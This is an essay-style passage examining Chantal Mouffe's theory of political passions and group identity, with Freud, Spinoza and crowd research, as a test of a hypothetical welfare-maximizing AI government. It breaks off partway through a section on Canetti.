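# Passions, group identity and the limits of AI government that maximizes welfare

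## What a welfare-optimizing AI government is and why group conflict tests it

A welfare-optimizing AI government is a hypothetical government in which an AI system picks policies by maximizing a measure of people's welfare or of their combined preferences. Politicians and officials might still exist under it, but they would not choose the policies. The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe mainly criticizes theories of democracy among human beings, rather than AI government. Her *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000) argues that the leading theories ignore the passions and collective identities that move people in politics. If she is right, a government built to maximize welfare would seem to ignore them even more completely.

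No state has such a government. The nearest in name is Albania's, which has given a place to an AI system called Diella. Prime Minister Edi Rama told the UN General Assembly that Albania created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), a news report from Kosovo. In October 2026 the country's Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition lawmakers to annul the decrees behind the appointment. The judges stressed that the use of AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). They rejected the case partly because the lawmakers lacked standing, so the ruling does not settle what powers a future constitution might give an AI. But on the court's reading, Diella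 has no public power of its own, including the power to choose policies for a country.

The hypothetical is still worth taking seriously, because people tend to copy what gets good results. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on law and AI, predicts "significant pressures" to hand decisions to AI systems if they come to exceed human abilities across a wide range of tasks. In its example, a company that would rather keep its human staff may have to replace them once its rivals have automated. But the paper doubts that people would want to accept AIs fully replacing human participation in government, even if the AIs served their users faithfully. The company example only partly applies to a town, because no rival can drive its government out of business, but residents could still press for the change if they compared their town with a better-run neighbour.

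### What the system would maximize

Economists use the term social welfare function for a rule that turns everyone's individual welfare or preferences into one ranking of policies. The simplest such rule adds:

W(p) = u₁(p) + u₂(p) + … + uₙ(p)

Here p is a policy, such as a budget or a bus timetable, and n is the number of people who live under it. The utility u₁(p) is a number for how well the policy serves person 1, u₂(p) is the same for person 2, and so on up to person n. W(p) is the sum of these utilities. The government computes W for every policy open to it and adopts the one with the highest total. Adding utilities makes sense only if they all share a scale, so that one unit for a farmer counts as much as one unit for a nurse.

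Suppose there are three residents, and money for either a clinic or a road. The clinic gives them utilities of 5, 5 and 2, which add up to 12. The road gives them 9, 1 and 1, which add up to 11. The system builds the clinic, although the first resident would have been much better off with the road. A planner can also multiply each person's utility by a weight before adding. If the first resident's utility counted double, the clinic would total 17 and the road 20, and the system would build the road. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that a planner who sets such weights is making a value judgement, and that a planner who sets them all equal is making one too. (They work with an average where the formula above has a sum; for a fixed population the two rank policies identically.)

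The two variants of a welfare-optimizing AI government differ in where the utilities come from. One maximizes measured welfare, calculating each person's utility from their income, health and reported satisfaction. The other maximizes aggregated preferences, calculating utility from what people want, as shown by votes, surveys or rankings. The results can differ. For example, a childless couple may want the village school to stay open, even if it leaves them somewhat worse off, because they feel that a village without a school isn't really a village. The preference variant counts that wish directly, while the measured variant reflects it only if closing the school makes the couple poorer, sicker or less satisfied when surveyed.

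*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates the first variant on a small scale. A language model played each of 100 workers, with biographies and skills based on US census data, while an AI planner set income tax rates in seven brackets. A worker's utility depended on after-tax income, hours worked and, in one version, satisfaction with the taxes. The planner proposed a tax schedule, let the workers adjust their hours, and then revised the schedule based on the resulting incomes and utilities. It tried to maximize the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income, so a unit of utility for someone earning $20,000 counted ten times as much as a unit for someone earning $200,000. When the workers had long enough to adapt, the planner reached about 90 percent of the best attainable welfare. The simulation is far simpler than governing people, but it includes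 the whole loop of measuring utilities, adding them up and adjusting policy.

In *The AI Economist* (2021), an earlier system of the same kind, researchers trained the AI once to maximize a utilitarian measure of social welfare and once to maximize equality multiplied by productivity, and it adapted its taxes to each objective. Someone outside the system had to choose W, and someone would have to do the same when founding an AI government.

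The second variant draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's conflicting preferences into one decision. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns preferences into a decision. They want to give the public more control over AI, and they say explicitly that they do not want to reduce democratic government to the aggregation of preferences. A government of the second variant would reduce it in this way.

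### Mouffe's account of politics

Mouffe (2016), in *Democratic Politics and Conflict*, distinguishes "politics" from "the political". Politics is the set of practices, discourses and institutions through which people try to establish order and live together, from parliaments and parties to local council meetings. The political is the dimension of antagonism in all human societies, the ever-present possibility that a difference between groups will harden into enmity. On her account, this happens when people start to see others, whom they had taken to be merely different, as calling their identity into question and threatening their existence. She holds that any kind of difference can harden this way, whether religious, ethnic or economic, though most never do, and that no institution can abolish the possibility. Mouffe bases this conclusion on a theory of how identities form rather than on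 a survey of conflicts, so it is only as sound as the theory.

Mouffe sets her view against two models of democracy. The aggregative model treats democracy as a way of combining the interests or preferences individuals already have. She traces it to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who defined democracy as a system in which people accept or reject their leaders at competitive elections, and to Anthony Downs, who developed the idea in the 1950s. Writers in this tradition gave up on the common good, thought self-interest motivates people, and expected bargains between interests to bring more stability than mass participation. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, describes a closely related view, in which politics aims at "the optimal compromise between given, and irreducibly opposed, private interests" and the decisive act is the secret vote. A welfare-optimizing AI government follows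 this model but replaces the contest between parties with a calculation. The preference variant might keep the ballot as one source of data among several.

In the deliberative model, free and equal citizens reason together towards decisions that all could accept. John Rawls looks for principles that people would choose if they set aside their particular circumstances and interests. Jürgen Habermas describes an ideal discussion in which everyone has the same chance to speak, to question the agenda and to challenge the rules. Habermas and his followers grant that real debates fall short of this ideal, which they attribute to practical limits. Mouffe thinks they fall short in principle, because ending any debate means making a decision that excludes other possibilities. Like the deliberative theorists, she is dissatisfied with the aggregative model, but she holds that both models start from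 individuals who calculate or reason, and so miss how people come to feel part of a "we". Adding some deliberation to an optimizer would not change how it decides, since an AI that convened a citizens' assembly and then polled the town would still be adding up individual preferences.

Mouffe bases her own model on a distinction between antagonism and agonism. Antagonism is a struggle between enemies, who deny each other's right to exist or to take part. Agonism is a struggle between adversaries. An adversary is, in Mouffe's phrase, "a legitimate enemy", whose ideas one fights but whose right to defend them one accepts. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree, often bitterly, about what it requires. In *Democratic Politics and Conflict*, Mouffe contrasts them with competitors, who seek office without trying to change the existing order of power. In a struggle between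 adversaries, one side's project has to be defeated, under procedures that both sides accept. Adversaries do compromise, but Mouffe regards these compromises as pauses in a continuing confrontation.

The task of democratic politics, then, is to turn antagonism into agonism. Success by this standard depends on how winners and losers regard each other after a decision, rather than on a high total. W reflects this only if whoever designs the utilities finds a way to include it.

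### The dispute over the town hall

An invented town illustrates the difficulty. It has 100 residents, 60 in group A and 40 in group B. Each group has its own language and emblem, and the two disagree about which ones the town hall should display. A welfare-optimizing AI government runs the town well. The roads are sound, the clinics see patients promptly, and incomes are good in both groups.

The example assumes these comfortable conditions because in most real disputes of this sort one group is also poorer or worse served, which makes it hard to tell how much of its anger is about the emblem and how much is about the clinic. Here the clinic is fine, so any remaining grievance is about the town hall, and the AI cannot remove it by fixing a neglected service.

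Horowitz (1993), in *Democracy in Divided Societies*, explains why people would quarrel over a sign. He argues that people in divided societies fight over citizenship and privileges, and also over whose norms and practices the state symbolically adopts as its own. Laws that made Georgian the official language of Georgia, or Kazakh that of Kazakhstan, symbolized the priority of the group that spoke it. Moldova's proportions were close to those of the invented town. Romanian speakers made up less than two-thirds of the population, and when their language was declared official, the Russian, Gagauz and Ukrainian minorities took this to mean that Moldova was for Moldovans. Horowitz's cases come mostly from severely divided societies. He puts Switzerland, Canada and Belgium in a milder category, where other divisions compete with ethnicity and soften it. The description of the town doesn't establish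 how severely divided it is.

Displaying both languages may settle the matter in some places, but Belfast suggests why it might not in others. The city council's Irish-language policy provides for signs in English and Irish at City Hall. Tuairisc.ie's *Achrann i gComhairle Cathrach Bhéal Feirste agus comharthaíocht thrítheangach molta* reports a row in the council after a member of the unionist party TUV proposed signs in English, Irish and Ulster Scots instead, so the number of languages was itself in dispute.

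The case is hard for both kinds of optimizer. A system that maximizes measured welfare may find that the display changes nobody's income or health. The dispute then shows up only in reported satisfaction, where a lasting sense of belonging to the wrong group could look much like annoyance at roadworks. A system that aggregates preferences does record the dispute, but as 100 separate wishes about a sign, when the residents are arguing about whose town it is. The result depends on which inputs are counted, and weighting them is not a neutral solution. If the designers count each B resident for more, to protect the minority, they have made an official statement about the standing of the two groups, which is what the residents are arguing about.

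In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take‑over of democracy*, the philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2023) draws a general conclusion from difficulties like these. He argues that algorithms suit well-defined problems, whereas politics consists of making decisions when the objectives themselves are contested or unclear. He does not deny that people could hand politics to an AI, but he expects that they would get worse decisions on the central questions if they did. He also describes AI as bound to binary categories and unable to cope with ambiguity or context, which is a poor description of current language models. His point about objectives is stronger because it does not depend on how capable the system is. A maximizer needs something to maximize, and the town's residents disagree about what a good outcome would be. Even a system that understood both groups perfectly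 might have to act on a W that one of them rejects.

Two questions follow. The first is whether a welfare-optimizing AI government can answer the groups' demand. Choosing a display is easy, since any rule that breaks ties will produce one. Answering the demand would mean that people who lose, or who get half of what they wanted, still regard the town hall as theirs too, or at least accept the result as adversaries would. The second question is whether the groups will turn against the government if it cannot answer their demand. Under a human council, B's residents can blame A's councillors and campaign to replace them. When an AI chooses, they may still blame A, whose numbers or wishes decided the total. They may also turn against the AI, and some of A's residents could have reasons to join them.

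## Mouffe's argument that politics runs on passions

Mouffe uses "passions" to mean the common affects that people mobilize in politics when they form a "we" and a "they". An affect here is a felt state that moves someone to act, such as hope, fear or indignation, and it is common when people share it as members of a group. In *The affects of democracy* (2018), a lecture she gave in Sofia, Mouffe says she prefers the word to "emotions" because emotions usually belong to individuals, whereas politics always deals with collective identities. She grants that one person alone can have a passion, but she also chooses the word for its more violent connotations, which suggest a confrontation between groups.

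The definition of passions excludes individual emotions, interests and moral convictions, as the invented town shows. Suppose the town hall puts up group A's emblem alone. One woman is furious because a clerk was rude when she asked about it, an emotion that an apology might end. A printer objects out of interest, because he will lose the contract for forms in B's language. A retired judge from group A objects out of moral conviction. She thinks every public building should treat its users' languages equally, and would say the same of a town she had never visited. Passions arise when residents from group B gather in the square and feel that A has done this to "us". The printer may well be in that crowd, since a group can rally around an interest or a principle. Mouffe, for example, wants the left to mobilize passions in defence of equality.

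A passion is also more than a strong preference. Suppose each of A's 60 residents would gain 1 unit of utility from having only A's emblem, and each of B's 40 residents would lose 2. Total utility would change by 60 − 80 = −20, so a welfare-optimizing AI government would reject the plan although a majority wants it. Such a government can therefore account for how strongly people feel. But the utility figures don't show that B's residents feel this way together, as members of B, or that the same people might feel quite differently in a few years if another division, say between tenants and landlords, came to matter more to them.

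### The argument step by step

Mouffe does not number her premises, but her argument comes to this:

1. Political actors are collective. People act in politics as members of a "we", such as a nation, a class or a movement.
2. People make collective identities. No group has an essence that settles in advance who belongs to it and what it wants.
3. Making a collective identity takes affective investment. People have to feel attached to the group, and merely fitting its description is not enough.
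4. The aggregative model sees only individuals with interests, and the deliberative model sees only individuals with reasons and moral concerns.
5. Both models therefore misdescribe what democratic politics has to handle.

The first premise is partly a matter of definition. Mouffe holds that properly political conflicts always involve a choice that reason alone cannot decide. If two departments haggle over a budget and split the difference, she can say that their conflict was not properly political, so peaceful bargaining can never be evidence against the premise. The premise fits disputes like the one over the town hall, where people plainly act as members of groups, but it leaves open how much of a government's work consists of such disputes.

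The second premise, which Mouffe states in her 2000 paper, is that political practice helps to form groups rather than just representing ones that already exist. People who feel that they have lost their say may join a movement against immigrants or one against financial elites, and their situation doesn't determine which. This is the core of her explanation of right-wing populism. The third premise explains why some groups form and others don't. People born in 1980 have a birth year in common but have never acted together politically, because they lack what Mouffe, borrowing Freud's term, calls a libidinal investment.

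In her fourth premise, Mouffe criticizes both models as individualist and rationalist. She calls them individualist because they start from people who exist before society and already have rights, along with either utilities to maximize or a capacity to reason. She argues that such people are abstractions, separated from the language, culture and power relations that make people individuals. She calls the models rationalist because they rely on a rational procedure to settle what divides people.

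The phrase "only interests" describes the aggregative model too narrowly. It fits Anthony Downs's self-interested voters, but a social welfare function accepts preferences with any content, including a wish to see one's own group honoured. Mouffe's better point is that the model takes preferences as given. It can include that wish, but it doesn't explain how 40 people came to share it or what might make them drop it.

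### What Mouffe takes from Spinoza and Wittgenstein

Mouffe explains how attachments form by using the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza's distinction between an affection (*affectio*) and an affect (*affectus*). An affection is the state of a body when another body acts on it. This state acts on the person's general striving to go on existing, which Spinoza called the *conatus*, and produces an affect, which makes the person desire something in particular and act accordingly. For example, when a resident of B watches a parade with B's flags and songs, the affection is her state as the parade acts on her. The pride that follows is the affect, and it makes her want to join the campaign about the town hall. If hundreds of her neighbours respond in the same way, they share an affect.

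Mouffe also adopts Spinoza's principle that only a stronger, opposing affect can displace an affect. The town's AI could send every resident of B a chart proving that both groups wait equally long at the clinic. If Spinoza is right, the chart won't displace their resentment unless it makes them feel something stronger, perhaps pride in the town they share with A. Mouffe's version of the principle is hard to test because she offers no way to measure an affect's strength except by seeing which affect prevails.

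Mouffe draws on the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's account of what people must share before they can agree on anything. Two people can agree on the definition of a word and still apply it differently. To communicate, they also need to agree in their judgements about cases, and they acquire this agreement by living and acting together, which Wittgenstein called sharing a form of life. On this view, rules are summaries of practices. Mouffe infers that no procedure for settling disputes can be purely neutral or work on its own merits, since it depends on the practices of the people who use it. Wittgenstein also thought there was a limit to what reasons can settle. He wrote that he would give reasons to someone who held a principle irreconcilable with his own, but that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion".

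Mouffe concludes that people become loyal to democracy by taking part in it, and that arguments about its rationality do little to create that loyalty. She likens the loyalty to what Wittgenstein, writing about religious belief, called "a passionate commitment to a system of reference". The comparison needs more support than she gives it, since people often give reasons for preferring one constitution to another.

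Together, the ideas Mouffe borrows describe a causal chain in which practices such as parades, meetings and elections affect people, these affections produce common affects, and the common affects produce desires and political action. No group is bound to have any particular affect, because different practices would have produced different ones. If Mouffe is right, an AI government that maximizes welfare could publish a flawless justification for every policy and still win little loyalty from residents who took no part in making any of them.

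### From the lecture of 2002 to the book of 2022

Mouffe made the central claim well before she developed this theory of the passions. Her 2000 paper still refers to "passions and emotions" without distinguishing them. In 2002 she devoted her inaugural lecture at the University of Westminster to the subject. The French version, *Le politique et la dynamique des passions* (2003), already makes the same criticism of both models. It advises democratic parties to engage with people's desires and fantasies, and to coax the passions by building collective identities around democratic aims. She adds that reason should remain in politics but that its place needs rethinking. The lecture relies on the idea of the constitutive outside, that an identity exists only through its difference from something it excludes. It does not mention Freud or Spinoza. By 2018 she had distinguished passions from emotions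 and added the account of how they arise. A later article, *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, repeats the 2018 definition almost word for word.

*Towards a Green Democratic Revolution* (2022) applies the claim to climate policy. In *Green Democratic Revolution*, an excerpt from the book, Mouffe supports the American proposals for a Green New Deal, which combine cuts in emissions with measures against poverty and racial inequality, including guaranteed work for the unemployed. But she doubts that these proposals can generate the common affects needed to carry them out. She argues that ideas gain force only when they meet affects, and that to do so they must connect with meanings that already move people, such as democracy. She therefore proposes the name "Green Democratic Revolution", under which she hopes trade unionists, feminists, anti-racists and others will come to see themselves as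 one "we".

Her main example is the British election of 2019. In an interview about the book (*Chantal Mouffe*, Democracy in Action), she says that the Conservatives had no programme, only slogans such as "Get Brexit Done!" that made voters feel empowered. Labour, she says, had a full programme but presented it "as if citizens were clients" for whom the party would do things. But the Conservatives did publish a manifesto, and the result has too many possible explanations to establish that affects decided it. In *Popular passions and the left*, a review of the book, Mike Phipps (2023) offers a somewhat better comparison, between Labour's campaigns of 2017 and 2019, which had the same leader. He thinks the slogan "For the many, not the few" appealed to voters in 2017 in a way that the long list of policies in 2019 did not. But Brexit had become a far more pressing issue by 2019, so this comparison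 doesn't isolate the effect of a slogan either.

The remark about clients fits a welfare-optimizing AI government even better than it fits Labour, since such a government does everything for its citizens and requires only data from them. Mouffe doesn't draw this conclusion or discuss AI systems that choose policies. She does say in the interview that "we are being governed more and more by algorithms", but her example is digital healthcare, and she treats the trend as part of an authoritarian turn in economic policy.

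Phipps thinks that much of the book restates Mouffe's earlier positions, and the texts support this. He also recalls that progressives championed reason because rationally motivated people can define and pursue their own interests, which is a good argument for letting them govern themselves. Someone could therefore use Mouffe's claim to argue that passionate citizens would do better to leave policy to a dispassionate machine, but she never says that passions make people unfit to govern. She thinks passions are what make people take part in politics at all, and she criticizes centre parties for dismissing their opponents' voters as irrational.

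### Whether passions can be educated

The political theorist Mihaela Mihai (2014), in *Theorising agonistic emotions*, agrees that nobody can remove passions from politics, but she finds Mouffe's treatment of them "rather schematic" and offers a finer one by comparing hope with indignation. Hope draws people towards something they want. Indignation is caused by a wrong, targets whoever committed it, and aims to correct it. These details can determine whether a group faces adversaries or enemies. In Mihai's example, Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech of 1963, King was indignant about racial inequality, but he addressed white Americans as brothers and appealed to an idea of equality that their constitution already contained. Residents of B who are indignant about a decision and want it reversed are in a similar position, but if their target is A's presence in the town, they have an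 enemy. Mouffe's definition of passions covers both cases and does not help to distinguish them.

Mihai's main complaint is that Mouffe neglects the education of passions. Mouffe's remedies for dangerous passions are to provide arenas where opponents can confront each other, to keep the parties of left and right distinct, and to stop describing opponents as evil. These remedies change what is available to citizens without asking them to do anything about their own passions. Mihai wants citizens to examine the beliefs behind their attachments and decide which attachments are compatible with respect for an adversary, a proposal she takes from Cheryl Hall's *The Trouble with Passion* (2005). Matthew Jones similarly says in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project* (2014) that Mouffe doesn't adequately explain what persuades people to act democratically and respect their adversaries.

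Mouffe's use of Wittgenstein partly answers this objection. Practices educate people, who learn to treat opponents as adversaries much as they learn a language, by joining in with others who already do it. She therefore calls for more institutions and forms of life that foster identification with democratic values. But she doesn't say which practices have this effect and which only teach people to hate each other more skilfully. When the political sociologist Amanda Machin, interviewing her for Democracy in Action, asked whether parties engage affects spontaneously or by deliberate strategy, Mouffe described the 2019 election, which illustrates success and failure but doesn't explain how either comes about. The objection doesn't refute her premises, but it shows that her account of how to turn enemies into adversaries is unfinished.

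### Whether emotions contain judgements

Mihai's proposal rests on a theory of emotion that raises a harder problem for Mouffe. Cognitivists such as Martha Nussbaum hold that emotions contain judgements or depend on them. Robert Solomon, whom Mihai quotes, went further and said that an emotion is a judgement, or a set of judgements, about ourselves and our place in the world. Richard Wollheim more cautiously described emotion as an attitude that colours the world for us. He held that thought can strengthen or elaborate this attitude without turning it into enquiry.

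If either is right, reasons can change emotions. Someone who is angry because she thinks a colleague insulted her will normally stop being angry, or at least see that she ought to, when she learns that he was talking about somebody else. The resentment of B's residents may likewise contain the judgement that the town regards them as second-class citizens, and evidence bears on whether that is true. A deliberative democrat could then address a good part of the passions by addressing the judgements in them. Premise 4 would be much weaker, and the chart of clinic waiting times might help.

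Mihai argues that Mouffe needs some version of cognitivism, because it makes no sense to talk of redirecting passions towards democratic aims unless passions can respond to persuasion. She does not think that reasons can influence every emotion, and she accepts that emotions are partly biological and that people do not fully understand themselves.

Mouffe could accept this without giving up her main point. Whether an emblem insults "us" depends on who "we" are. A resident who stopped thinking of herself as a member of B might stop feeling insulted, even though the sign and the intentions behind it had not changed. Reasons can correct her judgement about what A's residents meant, but it is less clear what reason could show her whether she ought to identify with B. So cognitivism limits Mouffe's argument more than it refutes it. She can't treat all passion as opposed to reason, and she has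 to accept that argument does more to create allegiance than her reading of Wittgenstein suggests. But how people come to identify with a group still falls outside both of the models she criticizes.

### The deliberative reply

Marcos Engelken-Jorge (2010), in *"Pasiones", identidades colectivas y deliberación*, argues that Mouffe is attacking the wrong idea of reason. He says she treats reason as drawing correct conclusions from given premises, so anyone who moves from one set of premises to another must have done something other than reason. This is why she says that accepting an adversary's view resembles a conversion. Habermas is interested in a different kind of argument, in which people make claims, challenge them and defend them in conversation. Residents who start from "the town hall should show who founded the town" and "the town hall should show who lives here" share no premise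 from which a solution follows. By talking, they may still come to understand both principles differently, and that change would be neither a deduction nor a conversion.

Engelken-Jorge adds that people could be confined to incompatible frameworks only if their words had precise meanings. He cites the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who held that words and even principles are ambiguous and change with the situations in which people use them. Jacques Derrida, on whom Mouffe relies, also denied that anyone can fix a meaning permanently. Derrida's view therefore gives her reason to expect people to move between opposing positions more than she allows.

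The objection undermines Mouffe's inference that deep disagreement makes a rational solution impossible, because two sides with different starting points may still reason their way towards each other. It does much less damage to her claim about allegiance. Mouffe acknowledged in 2000 that deliberative democrats work with a different kind of rationality from the calculation of means and ends, but she argued that replacing one kind with the other doesn't explain why anyone becomes attached to democratic institutions. Engelken-Jorge's account of informal argument doesn't explain it either.

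Deliberative democrats can reply that their model already has room for such attachments. As Engelken-Jorge reports, Habermas knows that deliberation rarely ends in consensus and that most decisions burden some people more than others. Those who lose out need a reason to accept these decisions, and a feeling of belonging together gives them one when moral argument doesn't motivate them enough. He also knows that this feeling can turn into hatred of foreigners. He believes that people can keep the solidarity and shed nearly all of the exclusion if they attach themselves to democratic principles, interpreted through their own country's history and culture. In 2004 he pointed to signs that this change had begun: people were debating healthcare reform, immigration and the Iraq war in terms of justice, where they might once have appealed to the nation's destiny.

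So the deliberative model does not consider only reasons. But later events have weakened Habermas's evidence for the change. By 2018 Mouffe could point to right-wing parties in several European countries that had won support by promising democracy for "true nationals". Although Engelken-Jorge criticizes Mouffe, he concedes that collective identities are probably less attached to principles than Habermas would like. He also accepts that people reason together in the way Habermas hopes only under restrictive conditions. Even the more encouraging results of deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens studies and discusses an issue before giving an opinion, depend on such conditions.

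The remaining disagreement between Mouffe and Habermas is largely about which comes first, a fair procedure or attachment to a community. Habermas thinks a fair procedure makes decisions legitimate and solidarity helps people live with them, whereas Mouffe thinks people have to be attached to a community and its practices before they will accept any procedure as fair. If the residents of B came to accept an unwelcome display because the discussion had been open and equal, although they felt no attachment to the town, that would support Habermas's view.

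### What follows for a government that optimizes

If Mouffe's argument succeeds in this reduced form, the models leave out how citizens come to act as a "we" and what makes them stop. A welfare-optimizing AI government based on the aggregative model alone would leave out the same things.

But a designer who knows about an omission can try to repair it, for instance by adding a measure of belonging to each resident's utility or having the AI predict how a decision will change the groups themselves. To prove that every such repair must fail, Mouffe would need another premise, such as that nobody can measure the attachments that matter, or that these attachments form only among people who make the decisions themselves. Her use of Wittgenstein lends some support to the second, since it makes allegiance depend on taking part. But residents might also take part by campaigning, arguing and voting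 on what the AI should maximize, so it does not establish that they must make the final decision.

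## Freud on what binds groups and Canetti on how voting ends a fight

Mouffe drew on Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, for the idea that groups need a libidinal investment, and on the novelist and essayist Elias Canetti for the idea that a vote is what remains of a battle. Freud's idea helps to explain how residents come to feel that they belong to group A, to group B or to the town. Canetti's idea bears on how a dispute between the groups could end with the losers still willing to live under the result.

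### How Freud thought a group forms

Freud's *Group Psychology and the Analysis of the Ego* (1922; German original 1921) starts from the French writer Gustave Le Bon, who argued that people in a crowd think, feel and act differently from how they would alone, as if they were under hypnosis. But Le Bon never explained who or what acts as the hypnotist in a crowd, or what unites its members. Other writers answered "suggestion", but Freud thought they used suggestion to explain everything without explaining suggestion itself.

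Freud's own answer was that love binds groups. He used the word libido for the energy of all the instincts that people call love, including friendship, love between parents and children, and devotion to ideas. He held that these instincts are all sexual in origin, but that people have diverted them from a sexual aim. He regarded libido as a quantity, "though not at present actually mensurable". Nobody has since found a way to measure it, so a designer could not simply add it to W.

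Freud distinguished love, as when a boy wants to have his mother, from identification, as when he wants to be like his father. Identification can also follow a loss. Freud mentions a child who was unhappy at losing a kitten, announced that he was now the kitten, and crawled about refusing to eat at table. It can also arise between people with no great affection for each other, once they notice something in common. In Freud's example, a girl at boarding school gets a letter from a secret love, becomes jealous and has a hysterical fit. Some of her friends then have fits too, because they would like a secret love affair. Freud thought that the members of a group identify with one another in the same way, through an important feeling that they share.

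In a group with a leader, the members share a feeling about the leader. Freud believed that one part of the mind, the ego ideal, watches and judges the rest. It holds the standards a child has absorbed from parents and others, and it serves as the conscience. Someone deeply in love stops criticizing the loved person, and whatever that person wants seems right. Freud said that the loved person has then taken the place of the ego ideal. He thought a hypnotist takes the same place, and he called hypnosis a group with two members.

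A larger group forms when many people do this with the same leader. In Freud's words, they have "substituted one and the same object for their ego ideal" and have therefore identified with one another. He gives the example of admirers who crowd around a singer or pianist after a concert. Each might well be jealous of the others, but since none can have the musician, they pay homage together, and their shared love unites them as a group.

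Freud's two main examples of groups were the Catholic Church and the army. Believers think Christ loves each of them equally, and soldiers think the same of their commander. Freud called this an illusion, but he thought both groups depended on it because it makes the believers brothers and the soldiers comrades. A welfare-optimizing AI government that gave every resident's utility the same weight would also treat residents equally, but they could know this without feeling that anyone loved them.

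### Interest, ideas and shared hatred

In his sixth chapter Freud wrote that he thought almost every close and lasting relationship produces some aversion and hostility, which people repress. Between larger units they hardly hide it. His examples were neighbouring towns, which are jealous rivals, and South Germans, who cannot stand North Germans. People behave as though anyone who differs from them were criticizing them and asking them to change. Yet inside a group this intolerance disappears for as long as the group lasts. Freud concluded that only love for others could limit people's self-love this much.

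Freud considered the objection that people who share an interest will tolerate one another without any love. He replied that such tolerance lasts no longer than the immediate advantage they get from working together. In the invented town, both groups benefit from the good roads and clinics. If Freud is right, these benefits keep the peace only while they last, and do nothing to make the residents of A and B fond of each other.

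But Freud immediately qualified his reply. He wrote that ties regularly form between people who work together, and that these carry the relationship beyond what is merely profitable. This is a problem for an AI government that does everything for its residents. People from both groups who sit on the committee that runs the clinic may come to like each other while arguing about opening hours, but if an AI runs it, they only sit in the same waiting room. The government could deliberately leave them some joint work, though the clinic might then be slightly worse.

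The qualification also makes Freud's claim hard to test. If cooperation stops when the profit does, he can say that only self-interest held the group together, and if it continues, he can say that love had developed in the meantime. A fair test would have to measure the ties separately, before the profit stopped.

A group may not need a living leader. Freud suggested that an idea or a widely shared wish could take the leader's place, and he saw religious groups, whose head is invisible, as a step in that direction. An AI government would therefore not fail merely because nobody could love it, since a town might unite around its history or its constitution instead.

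Freud added that the leader or idea could also be negative. Hatred of a particular person or institution "might operate in just the same unifying way" and create the same kind of ties as devotion. He listed this among questions for further study and did not work out how it fits his formula. It doesn't fit easily, since people don't put something they hate in the place of their conscience. His boarding school example offers a better explanation, that each person identifies with the others because she sees that they feel as she does. Hatred could then unite people who share no leader or programme, including people from both A and B who have come to hate the government itself.

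By 1930 Freud believed that people have an inborn aggressive instinct, and he used it to explain feuds between neighbouring and closely related peoples, such as the Spanish and the Portuguese or the English and the Scots. He had earlier called this the narcissism of minor differences, but he admitted that the name "does not do much to explain it". He now saw it as a convenient and fairly harmless outlet for aggression that helps the members of each group hold together. He thought that a considerable number of people can always be united in love as long as there are outsiders to receive their aggression, and he wondered what the Soviets would do once they had exterminated their bourgeoisie.

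If Freud was right, a government can't end the rivalry between A and B by making their lives more alike, because small differences are enough to sustain it. But an instinct that everyone always has cannot by itself explain why some neighbours fight and others only joke about each other, or why people in one town quarrel over an emblem and people in another over a football club.

### What research on crowds leaves of Freud's theory

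Freud had little evidence for any of this. He took his description of crowds largely from Le Bon. His example of an army panicking when it loses its leader came from a comic play in which a soldier shouts that the general has lost his head and all the Assyrians run away. His example of a religious group dissolving came from the plot of an English novel about a forged inscription in a tomb in Jerusalem. He also traced groups back to a prehistoric horde under a despotic father, and reported that one critic had called this hypothesis a "Just-So Story".

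Freud admitted that comparing groups to hypnosis only shifted the question, since hypnosis was itself a riddle. He also reproached himself for stressing the leader too much when members also influence one another, though he then insisted that nobody can understand a group without its leader. Popa and Reynolds, in *Ambivalent Identifications*, criticize his account from within psychoanalysis. They accept that identification can trap people in fantasies of power or in self-reproach. But they deny that the remedy is simply to strengthen institutions such as churches and schools, and look for it in the qualities of the group itself.

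Studies of real crowds have weakened the theory more. In *The St. Pauls' Riot* (1984), the social psychologist Stephen Reicher examined a riot in the St Pauls district of Bristol in April 1980, which began after police raided a café. The crowd attacked the police and their cars but largely left homes alone, and did not chase the police beyond the district. Participants saw themselves as the St Pauls community defending itself against outsiders. Reicher concluded that people in a crowd start to think of themselves as members of a group and act on the norms they associate with it, rather than losing their identity as Le Bon had thought.

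No leader directed the crowd in St Pauls. Freud could say that the idea of the community had taken the leader's place, but then the residents' understanding of who they were explains what they did, and Freud's concept of the ego ideal adds little. Rioters may remember themselves as more principled than they were, but the pattern of the damage does not depend on their memories.

Reicher later studied a 1988 student demonstration in London that showed how a crowd's idea of itself can change within hours. Most of the students had come to protest peacefully and did not identify with the more militant ones. When the police blocked their way to Parliament and treated all of them as a threat, they began to see themselves as a single group opposed to the police. Their hostility grew out of what the two sides did to each other, so it can be explained without assuming a hostile instinct that was already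 there.

Research on emergencies also counts against Freud's account of panic. He expected people to panic when they face great danger without strong ties to one another, as in a theatre fire. Passengers on the London Underground trains that terrorists bombed in July 2005 were in roughly that position. But when John Drury, Chris Cocking and Reicher collected survivors' accounts, they found that strangers had often helped each other and that many survivors had felt a new sense of unity.

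Mouffe can give up the psychoanalysis and keep most of what she needs. People can still unite around a person, an idea or an enemy, and interests alone may still fail to hold them together. Researchers can test these claims without believing in libido. But without libido she has less reason to think that such ties are beyond argument or measurement. The people in St Pauls acted on beliefs about who they were and what the police had a right to do, and people can discuss such beliefs. Social psychologists measure identification by asking people how attached they feel to a group. An AI government could ask the same questions, though it would still have to decide what to do with the answers.

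### Canetti's two armies

In *Crowds and Power*, Canetti (1962) explained crowds without reference to a leader. He argued that people fear the touch of strangers and use houses, property and rank to keep their distance from one another, but lose this fear in a dense crowd. He called the decisive moment the discharge, when all the members get rid of their differences and feel equal. He thought that people form crowds for the sake of this moment, although he considered the equality an illusion, since they all go home afterwards to their own beds and possessions.

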